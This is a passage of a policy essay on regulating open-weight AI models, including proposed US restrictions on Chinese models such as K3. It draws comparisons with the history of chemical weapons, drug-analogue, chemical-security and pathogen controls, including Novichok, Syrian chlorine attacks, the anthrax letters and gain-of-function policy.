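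This is the most coherent position in the dispute, but it depends on China's cooperation, because the tests would have to be global to be effective, as Amodei accepted. Without that cooperation, the United States could enforce the testing rule against Moonshot only by stopping American companies from running an untested K3. That would be the kind of ban Amodei had just called useless against terrorists. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* accepts this consequence and would make access to the American market conditional on passing tests. Such a condition might persuade a developer that wants American customers to have its models tested, but it would not retrieve dangerous weights that had already been published.

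The same test might affect open and closed models unequally. A closed model could pass with the help of its filters, while an open one would have to pass on its weights alone, because users can remove any other safeguards. This reflects a real difference in risk, but it also means the rule would most burden developers of open models, who compete with the closed laboratories.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies approached the administration with an idea for a ban every three to five months. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.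 Amodei denied supporting a ban on open weights as a category, which doesn't strictly contradict that report. OpenAI's position was less clear. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that OpenAI signed the letter late, over the weekend before Amodei's statement.

The letter's signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that can host them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and mostly about money and market power. Since nearly every party stood to gain from the policy it preferred, motives are a poor guide to who was right. The British and American test results are more useful. In July they showed that an open model was dangerous to weakly defended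 networks but well behind the best closed models.

### What the government did next

Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the industry protested, they turned to making American open models more competitive, according to The Decoder. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the voluntary testing framework of August explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

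Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US government had put none of the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering narrower rules on who may use the models. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software built on those models. A section of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would ban the Defense Department from using models from at least ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek.

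The defence bill also covers models "substantially derived" from the banned ones through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. This is broader than any of the compute tests for altered models and avoids one of their weaknesses, because a change that takes little compute wouldn't remove a model from the list. But a contractor would have to know where its model came from, and developers often don't disclose this. A government can accept some uncertainty when it is only choosing its own suppliers, but the same definition would be much harder to defend in a criminal law.

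Another group of proposals would encourage American developers to publish more. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests giving the leading laboratories the protection from competition law they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers would have a commercial reason to accept the evaluations, but the plan would do nothing about a foreign laboratory that published without testing.

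The Commerce Department's November rule limited the chips Chinese companies can rent abroad and added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster. Moonshot expects the usual interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would give defenders more time before the next model, but people who have already downloaded K3 can keep using it.

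### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

An American law against publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence to post source code for strong encryption online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, each sued for the right to publish without one.

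In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. They struck down the licensing system as a "prior restraint", an order that stops speech before anyone has heard it, because officials had wide discretion, no firm deadline and no real supervision by the courts. The full court withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The ruling most favourable to publishers therefore isn't binding anywhere.

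*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is precedent in the four states its court covers. The judges agreed that source code is protected speech, comparing it to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. But they said the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

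A year later another federal appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court said that the program was speech but that the law targeted the program's function. Under the two cases, courts must seriously scrutinize restrictions on publishing code, but they can still uphold them.

Like source code, weights are information in a file that researchers publish alongside papers and that other researchers learn from studying. But no person wrote the numbers, and nobody can read an idea in them as a programmer reads an algorithm in source code. That makes them closer to object code, which the *Bernstein* panel expressly left out of its ruling. A publisher could answer that nobody can read the data in a music file either, yet the law protects the recording. The government would reply that a recording, unlike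 a model, can't be used to break into a computer network. No court has settled which comparison is better.

A rule on publishing is more open to this challenge than a rule on running a service. Requiring approval before someone may post a file looks much like the licensing system in *Bernstein*, and if the government refuses, the public never receives the information. A rule that makes a company filter dangerous requests or keep records governs a continuing business and leaves the company free to publish its research. Companies that run services can make speech arguments too, because their products are mostly words. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

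Restrictions on Chinese weights could also be challenged under the First Amendment. A foreign company publishing from Beijing has no rights under it, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. A student who wanted to download K3 could rely on that case. A cloud company forbidden to rent K3 to customers would have a weaker claim, and a defence contractor would have almost none, because the government may choose what it buys.

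Congress could make a law on publication easier to defend by defining the dangerous abilities narrowly, so that officials judged what a model can do rather than the ideas it expresses. The Supreme Court's rulings on film censorship suggest that officials would also need to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go to court promptly to stop a release. ARI's proposed 72-hour emergency order, with its early court review, comes closer to that standard than the MONITOR Act's general approval requirement. However, the government would need convincing test results before the weights were published, so it would need access to the model while the developer still had the only copy.

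## What have controls on chemicals shown?

Chemical law combines lists of named substances with broader rules about purposes, uses and families of substances. The lists determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go. The broader rules cover what the lists leave out, but they are harder to apply and often take effect only after someone has done harm.

### A ban on purposes, with lists for the inspectors

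The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 member states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a list. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. This test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

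The condition about quantities matters because an inspector can't see intentions. A small town's waterworks has an obvious reason to hold a month's supply of chlorine. If it held enough for a capital city, officials could demand an explanation without first proving what anyone planned to do.

The treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine much of what states must declare and inspectors may check. Schedule 1 has the tightest controls and includes nerve and blister agents. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider commercial uses, so the duties are lighter and generally start at larger amounts. For example, a state must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year.

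Each member state has to turn these obligations into law for the people and companies on its territory. In Britain, anyone who wants to produce, possess or use certain very toxic chemicals needs a licence, and officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A British laboratory can look up a substance and find out whether it needs a licence. But the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) counts 62 member states with only partial implementing laws or none.

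The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, as its head reported in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026):

| Type of site | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facilities | 11 |
| Schedule 2 facilities | 49 |
| Schedule 3 facilities | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 130 |

Nearly two thirds of the routine industry inspections were at plants that qualified without making a listed chemical. States must declare these plants because they make organic chemicals in bulk, usually more than 200 tonnes a year, and some of them could switch to making more dangerous ones. This requirement is triggered by an activity, large-scale manufacturing, so it covers sites that the lists alone would have missed.

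### Salisbury and the first change to the schedules

On 4 March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok group against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain. An American account in HSToday attributes the attack to Russia, which has denied it. The Soviet Union had developed these agents before the treaty took effect, but none was on its schedules.

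The attack was still a use of chemical weapons, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical used to kill. But no state had to declare Novichok agents as Schedule 1 chemicals at the time, and routine industry inspections were not designed to look for them.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change to Schedule 1 in October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and Russia made its own proposal. In April 2019 Russia objected to the first proposal and Burundi to the second, CBW Events (2019) reported, so both needed approval from the full conference of member states. Russia changed its position once other states accepted its additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference adopted both changes by consensus on 27 November 2019.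 They were the first changes ever made to the schedules, and they took effect in June 2020, some 27 months after the attack.

Some of that delay is necessary for a list that 193 countries will accept. If one government could add a chemical quickly, it could also use the list against a rival's industry. But the procedure gave the country accused of the attack a chance to delay the response.

Alastair Hay, a toxicologist at the University of Leeds, said the decision meant the OPCW could "keep tabs on these chemicals", according to The Wire. Murder with the agents was already forbidden, but listing them added declarations, inspections and the one-tonne limit.

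The same gap appeared in February 2026, when five European governments said their own investigations had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin, first found in a South American frog, is not on the schedules either. The head of the OPCW replied in March that any toxic chemical used to kill people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. That answer required no amendment to the treaty, but it came two years after Navalny's death, and the criterion had given inspectors no routine opportunity to find the toxin beforehand.

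### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine has never been on the schedules. Waterworks and factories use it in huge quantities, so strict controls on possession would burden thousands of ordinary sites and catch very few weapons. It was nevertheless used as a weapon in Syria's civil war. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) mentions its use in the town of Douma in April 2018. Under the general purpose criterion, a cylinder of chlorine held lawfully at a waterworks becomes a chemical weapon once someone intends to poison people with it.

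Proving such a case takes a long time. In January 2026, the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine at Kafr Zeita more than nine years earlier, on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. An earlier OPCW mission had already identified the weapon as an industrial chlorine cylinder, but investigators still had to establish who had flown the helicopter and under whose command. Syria had refused to admit their team until after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

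Tear gas is even harder to control, because the same grenade can be lawful or unlawful depending on who uses it and where. The treaty lets police use riot control agents but bans them as a method of warfare. In three reports, laboratories chosen by the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front lines in Ukraine contained one such agent. States must declare the riot control agents they hold but don't have to accept regular inspections of them. The OPCW's head told member states in 2025 that it was therefore impossible to verify that these agents were used only lawfully.

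Even the permitted purposes can be unclear. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a gas based on fentanyl-type drugs, and more than 120 hostages died. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, so governments could argue about whether the treaty allowed this. Its members settled the question only in 2021, 19 years later, when they decided that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is not consistent with law enforcement under the treaty. A rule based on purpose needs rulings like this to become predictable.

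A purpose rule also needs someone with authority to investigate. The OPCW's staff can't open a case on their own initiative. When Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan about allegations of chemical attacks in its civil war, the matter stayed with the governments because nobody had made a sufficiently substantiated request for the OPCW to do more.

### What inspectors destroyed, and what they missed

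The treaty's greatest success has been the destruction of the chemical weapons that states declared. On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the American stockpile, which was the last declared stockpile in the world. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the OPCW (2023). Eight states had declared them, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention notes. Nearly all of the total belonged to Russia (roughly 40,000 tonnes) and the United States (roughly 30,000 tonnes), according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

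These figures cover only what states declared. Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed an estimated 1,400 people. Inspectors verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, but they also found discrepancies in the declaration. From 2014 they recorded 26 outstanding issues, some involving large quantities of possible weapons, and by March 2026 they had resolved only seven.

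The inspectors recognised that Syria was hiding something, but they could not find it while the government was determined to conceal it. After Assad fell, the new authorities handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents and let inspectors interview people who had worked on the weapons programme. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The next month Syria declared empty munitions, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and another production facility, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014.

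Objects can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, experts from Syria's old programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked Syria to leave them in place, then waited until it was safe to travel. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found fragments at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

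Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not believe a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible. His government had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since it wanted the case closed. In July 2026 the OPCW restored the rights that Syria had lost in 2021. A declaration system can show that an account is incomplete, but locating Syria's missing weapons took a change of government, witnesses and paper records. Unlike computer files, those weapons were metal objects that stay in place for years unless somebody moves them.

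### Drug law and the problem of close variants

People who make illegal drugs have a commercial reason to invent substances that aren't on any list. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Its Schedule I, unrelated to the weapons treaty's, is the strictest and covers drugs that officials consider prone to abuse and without accepted medical use. At first, a chemist could slightly alter a listed drug, sell the new version until officials gathered the evidence to list it too, and then alter it again.

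Congress responded in 1986 with a law on analogues. It treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends it for human consumption and it resembles a drug in one of the two strictest schedules. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the substance's structure is "substantially similar" to the listed drug's, and either that it has a similar or stronger effect or that the seller claimed it did.

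Nobody can look up in advance whether an unlisted drug is similar enough to a controlled one to count as its analogue. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over one unlisted drug because chemists disagreed about its similarity, so the defendants could not have known that the law applied. Officials added that drug to the list the following year. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court also required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or that it had the features that made it an analogue. These rulings protect people from punishment they could not have foreseen, but they also make analogue cases expensive, because experts may have to argue about the same molecule again at the next trial.

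A third method is to list a whole family of chemicals. In February 2018 the U.S. government temporarily placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I as a class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made that permanent on 16 July 2025. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl in at least one of the ways the law specifies, whatever its effect on people. The act also lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances that meet the definition, but a substance that meets it is illegal even if it isn't on the list.

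The three methods would treat these invented substances differently:

| Substance | Listing by name | Analogue law | Fentanyl class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a strong new variant of fentanyl | Legal until officials list it | Illegal if prosecutors prove similarity and intended consumption | Illegal at once |
| B: a variant of fentanyl with no effect on people | Legal | Probably legal, unless the seller claims it works like a listed drug | Illegal |
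| C: an equally strong opioid with an unrelated structure | Legal until officials list it | Probably legal | Legal until officials list it |

Substance B is the main objection to the class rule. Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* notes that some fentanyl-related substances are less potent than fentanyl, although supporters of the act often described the class as more dangerous. Filter is a magazine critical of drug prohibition, but it is a basic fact of chemistry that similar molecules don't always have similar effects. The act sets a ten-year mandatory minimum sentence for trafficking in larger quantities, so a mistake about what belongs in the class could be very serious for a defendant.

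A second concern is that the controls may hold back useful compounds. A variant that blocked opioids instead of imitating them might help to treat overdoses, but Schedule I status makes research slow and costly. Congress partly addressed this in the same act. Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) describes provisions that make it easier to study any Schedule I substance. These provisions help a university that already wants to investigate a compound much more than they help a company deciding whether to invest in a family of molecules that the law presumes to be dangerous.

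Substance C shows that a class rule can still miss dangerous drugs outside the class. Nitazenes, a separate family of strong opioids, fall outside the definition of fentanyl-related substances, and US officials have been listing them one at a time. A class rule can cover variants of a drug that legislators already know is dangerous, but it doesn't help them identify new dangers in advance.

### A known substance put to a new use

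The US Toxic Substances Control Act takes another approach to substances that are safe in some settings and harmful in others. A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance. If the EPA has concerns, it can issue an order that allows production on conditions, such as limits on releases into water. The order binds only the company that gave notice, much as the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 bound only Anthropic.

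The EPA therefore often follows the order with a "significant new use rule" that applies to everyone else. The rule names the chemical and describes the uses that need review. Anyone planning one of those uses must tell the agency at least 90 days before starting. They cannot start until the EPA has reviewed the notice and made a decision, as the EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2023) states. The agency can ask about the chemical's identity, the amount produced, by-products, disposal, workers' exposure and existing test results, and it can limit or prohibit the use.

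An EPA rule on a specific chemical can require review only for certain uses. Suppose the EPA has approved an additive for industrial coatings, which factories apply in sealed equipment, and has designated any use in consumer sprays as a significant new use. A second manufacturer can supply the additive to factories without another review, but it must notify the EPA and wait for a review before putting the additive into spray paint.

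This combination allows the sealed industrial use, which a ban on the additive would stop, and requires further review before anyone sprays the additive in a kitchen, which a one-time approval would not. The rule also makes companies notify the regulator before the new exposure begins, whereas the general purpose criterion often leads to an investigation only after an attack.

The weakness is that officials have to think of the risky use first. If the EPA's rule mentioned sprays but not children's modelling clay, a toymaker could use the additive without giving notice. The agency can write broader rules that cover anything except the approved uses, but then it has to review more harmless proposals. It also can't call a use new if companies already use the chemical that way. Reviews can take much longer than 90 days when the agency is short of staff, so a small manufacturer with a good product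 might give up waiting.

The system depends on companies that have factories, keep records and want to stay in business. It would not stop someone planning a poisoning, who would have no reason to notify the EPA.

### A list that nobody can enforce

Some dangerous chemicals are easy to steal but too useful to ban. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress worried that terrorists might steal such chemicals from ordinary factories and warehouses, or attack the sites. From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards applied to sites holding "chemicals of interest" above set quantities.

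A fertiliser distributor, for example, could check its stock against the published list. If it held enough of a listed chemical, it had to report this to the Department of Homeland Security, which decided whether the site was high-risk. A high-risk site had to follow a security plan, admit inspectors and check its staff for links to terrorism. The trigger was therefore a stated quantity of a chemical, but the duties concerned conduct at the site. The programme applied regardless of anyone's intentions, which made sense because a bomb-maker could steal from an honest distributor with a broken fence.

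The programme ended on 28 July 2023 because Congress let its legal authority expire. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a senator blocked a motion to consider the bill shortly before the summer recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Even the industry's main trade groups supported bringing the programme back, the trade publication 3E reported.

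The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that ran the programme, can no longer inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* still carried a notice saying so in September 2025. Representative Laurel Lee of Florida tried to revive the programme through the annual defence bill, but there is no sign that Congress has since renewed it.

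Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, warned a month after the lapse that the risk was growing every day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023). CISA could be expected to want its lost power back, and her warning is hard to test, partly because the lapse also stopped the reports that would have shown which companies held which chemicals. The government's last complete information on these sites dates from July 2023, and it becomes less accurate each time a company opens a warehouse, changes its stock or hires someone.

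The federal regulations still list the chemicals and quantities, just as they contained the unused control on model weights until November 2026. Other laws still require many of the same sites to prevent leaks and explosions, but a company that follows those laws may have no federal duty to check whether a new worker is on a terrorist watch list.

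## What have controls on pathogens shown?

The United States controls dangerous pathogens in two ways. Laboratories must register before holding any agent on a federal list, and separate policies restrict experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Because of registration, officials know fairly well who lawfully holds which agents, but it does little to stop a trusted insider or to catch a sample that everyone wrongly believes is dead. The policies on experiments can cover unlisted pathogens, but scientists and officials have argued for more than a decade about which experiments count, and the policies mainly bind institutions that take federal money.

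### The Select Agent Program

The list covers "select agents and toxins", which include the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox, Ebola and several diseases of livestock and crops, as well as the poison ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together. In deciding what to list, they consider how much harm an agent does, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. The law requires them to review the list at least every two years. The agents most suited to deliberate mass harm are in Tier 1, which has stricter rules.

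Changing the list can take much longer than two years. Officials opened the file for one revision in 2019 and published the revision in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It removed African horse sickness virus and three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from farm animals. Those three species had been among the agents that laboratories most often registered with the CDC. Officials can add agents faster. In November 2021 they listed certain hybrids of two SARS coronaviruses with immediate effect and took comments afterwards.

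A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must describe its building and planned work and identify everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit the laboratory before it receives a certificate, which it must typically renew every three years. The FBI checks each person's records for anything that legally bars them from access, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. The laboratory also needs approval each time it transfers an agent, and the recipient must be registered.

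The annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures for 2024:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People with approved access | 8,902 |
| People refused access after a records check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Approved transfers | 231 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

Nobody fell ill from any of the 273 incidents. Eight of the nine losses were errors in the records, often because staff had used or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory, and the laboratory recovered the ninth sample. A "release" can be a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet, and need not mean that a pathogen left the laboratory.

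Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories, reported 190 of those releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. A hospital technician may handle a patient's sample on an open bench and learn only later that it contains a listed agent. Registration cannot prevent that, because the pathogen arrives with the patient. The hospital must then report the agent, and register, destroy the sample or send it to a registered laboratory.

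The programme reports that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory worker since 2003 and caused no known illness among the public. That is a good record, but it does not include harm from strains that officials have excluded from the rules. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a researcher at the University of Chicago, died after working with one such strain, a weakened form of plague. An undiagnosed medical condition apparently made him vulnerable. Laboratories can ask officials to exclude a weakened strain, and in 2024 officials refused the only new request.

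Inspectors' reports help laboratories correct faults, and the reports continued through a 43-day lapse in government funding in 2025. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) counted 164 inspection reports for that year and issued 88 per cent of them on time.

### A trusted insider and a sample that was not dead

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, who had authorised access to the spores. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

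At the time of the 2001 anthrax attacks, federal rules covered shipments of listed agents but not possession. Congress added registration and records checks by June 2002, but if the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins was responsible, neither would obviously have stopped him. He worked at a laboratory that would have qualified, and he had no known criminal record. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded in 2011 that his medical history should have disqualified him and that Army officials could have found it. Under rules issued in 2012, laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess whether people are suitable before giving them access and monitor them for warning signs afterwards. These checks depend on colleagues' willingness to report someone they know.

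The second failure was an honest mistake. In May 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax. Staff had treated the samples with radiation and believed the spores were dead. The programme does not control dead spores, so the shipments needed no transfer approval and the recipients did not have to be registered. Nobody noticed the mistake for about a decade, until a company in Maryland found that its sample would grow. The department eventually traced material from Dugway to nearly 200 laboratories, including those that had received it second-hand. Nobody fell ill, although more than 20 people took antibiotics as a precaution.

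More inspections of transfers would not have caught this, because nobody thought a controlled item was moving. The useful remedy was a rule about conduct. Laboratories now have to show that their method of killing an agent works before they treat the result as harmless. The CDC had made a similar mistake in 2014, when one of its laboratories exposed dozens of staff to anthrax that might still have been alive.

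Old samples cause a different problem, because a laboratory may not know it has them. In July 2014 a scientist clearing out a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. An international agreement allows only two laboratories to keep that virus, and the storeroom was in neither. Since 2003 officials have learned of at least 100 discoveries of listed agents in places not registered to hold them. A January proposal in the Federal Register (2024) included a duty to report such finds. This would help when people find samples and are honest about it, but it would not cover samples that remain undiscovered.

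### The cost to research

The best-known study of the programme's burden on research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (2010), by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues. They examined publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, with a common hospital bacterium as a comparison. The field grew, contrary to many scientists' fears. More people published more papers, and more institutions worked together. But the cost of each paper in research funding rose two- to fivefold, and researchers left the field faster than those who studied the hospital bacterium.

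The rules may not explain all of the rise in cost. Congress also greatly increased spending on biodefence after 2001, and much of that money went into new buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of this spending.

Approval can also be slow. In 2024 officials were still reviewing two applications for registration from 2019. They approved one that year, and the other applicant withdrew. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations, though this does not show that they left because of the rules. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

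### Synthetic DNA

A list of controlled pathogens works best when anyone who wants one has to get it from somebody else. In 2002, researchers in New York announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without a natural sample. The work took experts years, but companies have since made synthetic DNA much cheaper. Securing stored samples is no longer enough if a skilled person can make a virus from its genetic sequence.

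Officials responded first by extending the list to the genetic material of certain listed viruses, if it could give rise to infectious virus. The effect is visible in the programme's figures. In 2024 laboratories reported finding the genetic material of Eastern equine encephalitis virus, which mosquitoes carry, 338 times and the virus itself ten times.

It is harder to decide how much a sequence may change before it stops being the listed agent. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to possess smallpox virus or any derivative with more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers asked Congress to repeal the law, because several milder relatives of smallpox are at least that similar. Justice Department lawyers later interpreted the clause to exclude the natural relatives. The class rule on fentanyl raises the same difficulty.

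In 2010, a National Research Council committee considered whether regulators could stop listing agents by name and instead judge genetic sequences by what they would do. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous, and that this would not change soon. It thought sequences could still help define more clearly what counts as an agent already on the list.

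The other response was for suppliers to screen orders by comparing each one with the sequences of known dangerous agents and checking who the customer is. A group of large suppliers began doing this together in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. Screening regulates the sale, so it can stop a problem before anyone holds a dangerous agent. It also spares ordinary customers from registering, since most orders raise no concern and go straight through.

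Screening relies on a list too, and a new sequence may not resemble anything on it. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that screening software had missed some AI-designed variants of known toxins. Software makers issued a fix that caught most of them but not all. Screening also works only where suppliers do it. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory shift control from the DNA supplier to the machine's manufacturer.

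In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The requirement would not have applied to buyers without federal funding. A May 2025 executive order on biological research required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and called for laws to cover work without federal funding.

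### Which experiments are too dangerous?

The policies on experiments grew out of a dispute in 2011, when two research teams had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Supporters said the work would help governments to recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would copy the work. The government had no settled procedure for reviewing such "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse. It has since changed its rules repeatedly:

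| Policy | Work covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, dual-use research | Seven kinds of experiment on any of 15 listed agents | Funding agency reviews the risks and agrees precautions |
| 2017, pandemic pathogens | Work reasonably expected to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen | Health department panel reviews it before funding |
| 2024, combined policy | Both kinds of work, with a much longer list of agents | Institution and funding agency review it |
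| May 2025, executive order | Work that makes an agent more harmful or transmissible, if serious consequences could follow | Suspension of federal funding |
| July 2026, current policy | Seven kinds of outcome with any biological agent, if serious consequences could follow | No federal funding; outside review of borderline work |

The 2012 policy combined a test of the object with a test of the activity. It covered an experiment only if it involved one of the 15 agents and fell into one of the seven categories, so risky experiments on any other agent were outside it. A companion policy in 2014 set out what universities had to do. That year the government also paused funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS while it wrote broader rules.

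The 2017 framework dropped the list, but by 2021 the health department's panel had reviewed only three projects. Funding agencies decided which proposals to send to the panel, and they had to send only those they "reasonably anticipated" would create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Congress's audit office found in January 2023 that the department had never explained what that phrase meant. So few reviews could mean that dangerous proposals were rare, or that agencies failed to recognise them. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the panel worked mostly in private.

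The best-known argument was over an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity that paid for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. NIH decided the framework did not cover the work because the viruses had not been shown to infect people. In one experiment, mice given an altered virus became sicker than mice given the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this at once, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have started the pandemic.

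Senators accused NIH of funding "gain-of-function" research, and its officials denied it, but they were partly disagreeing about what the term meant. Many biologists use it for any new ability, including the ability of a vaccine strain to grow well in the laboratory. The officials meant only the narrow group of experiments that required review. If a policy used the broad meaning, reviewers would have to examine a great deal of ordinary microbiology. Applying the narrow meaning requires someone to predict an experiment's result, and researchers often run experiments because they can't predict the result.

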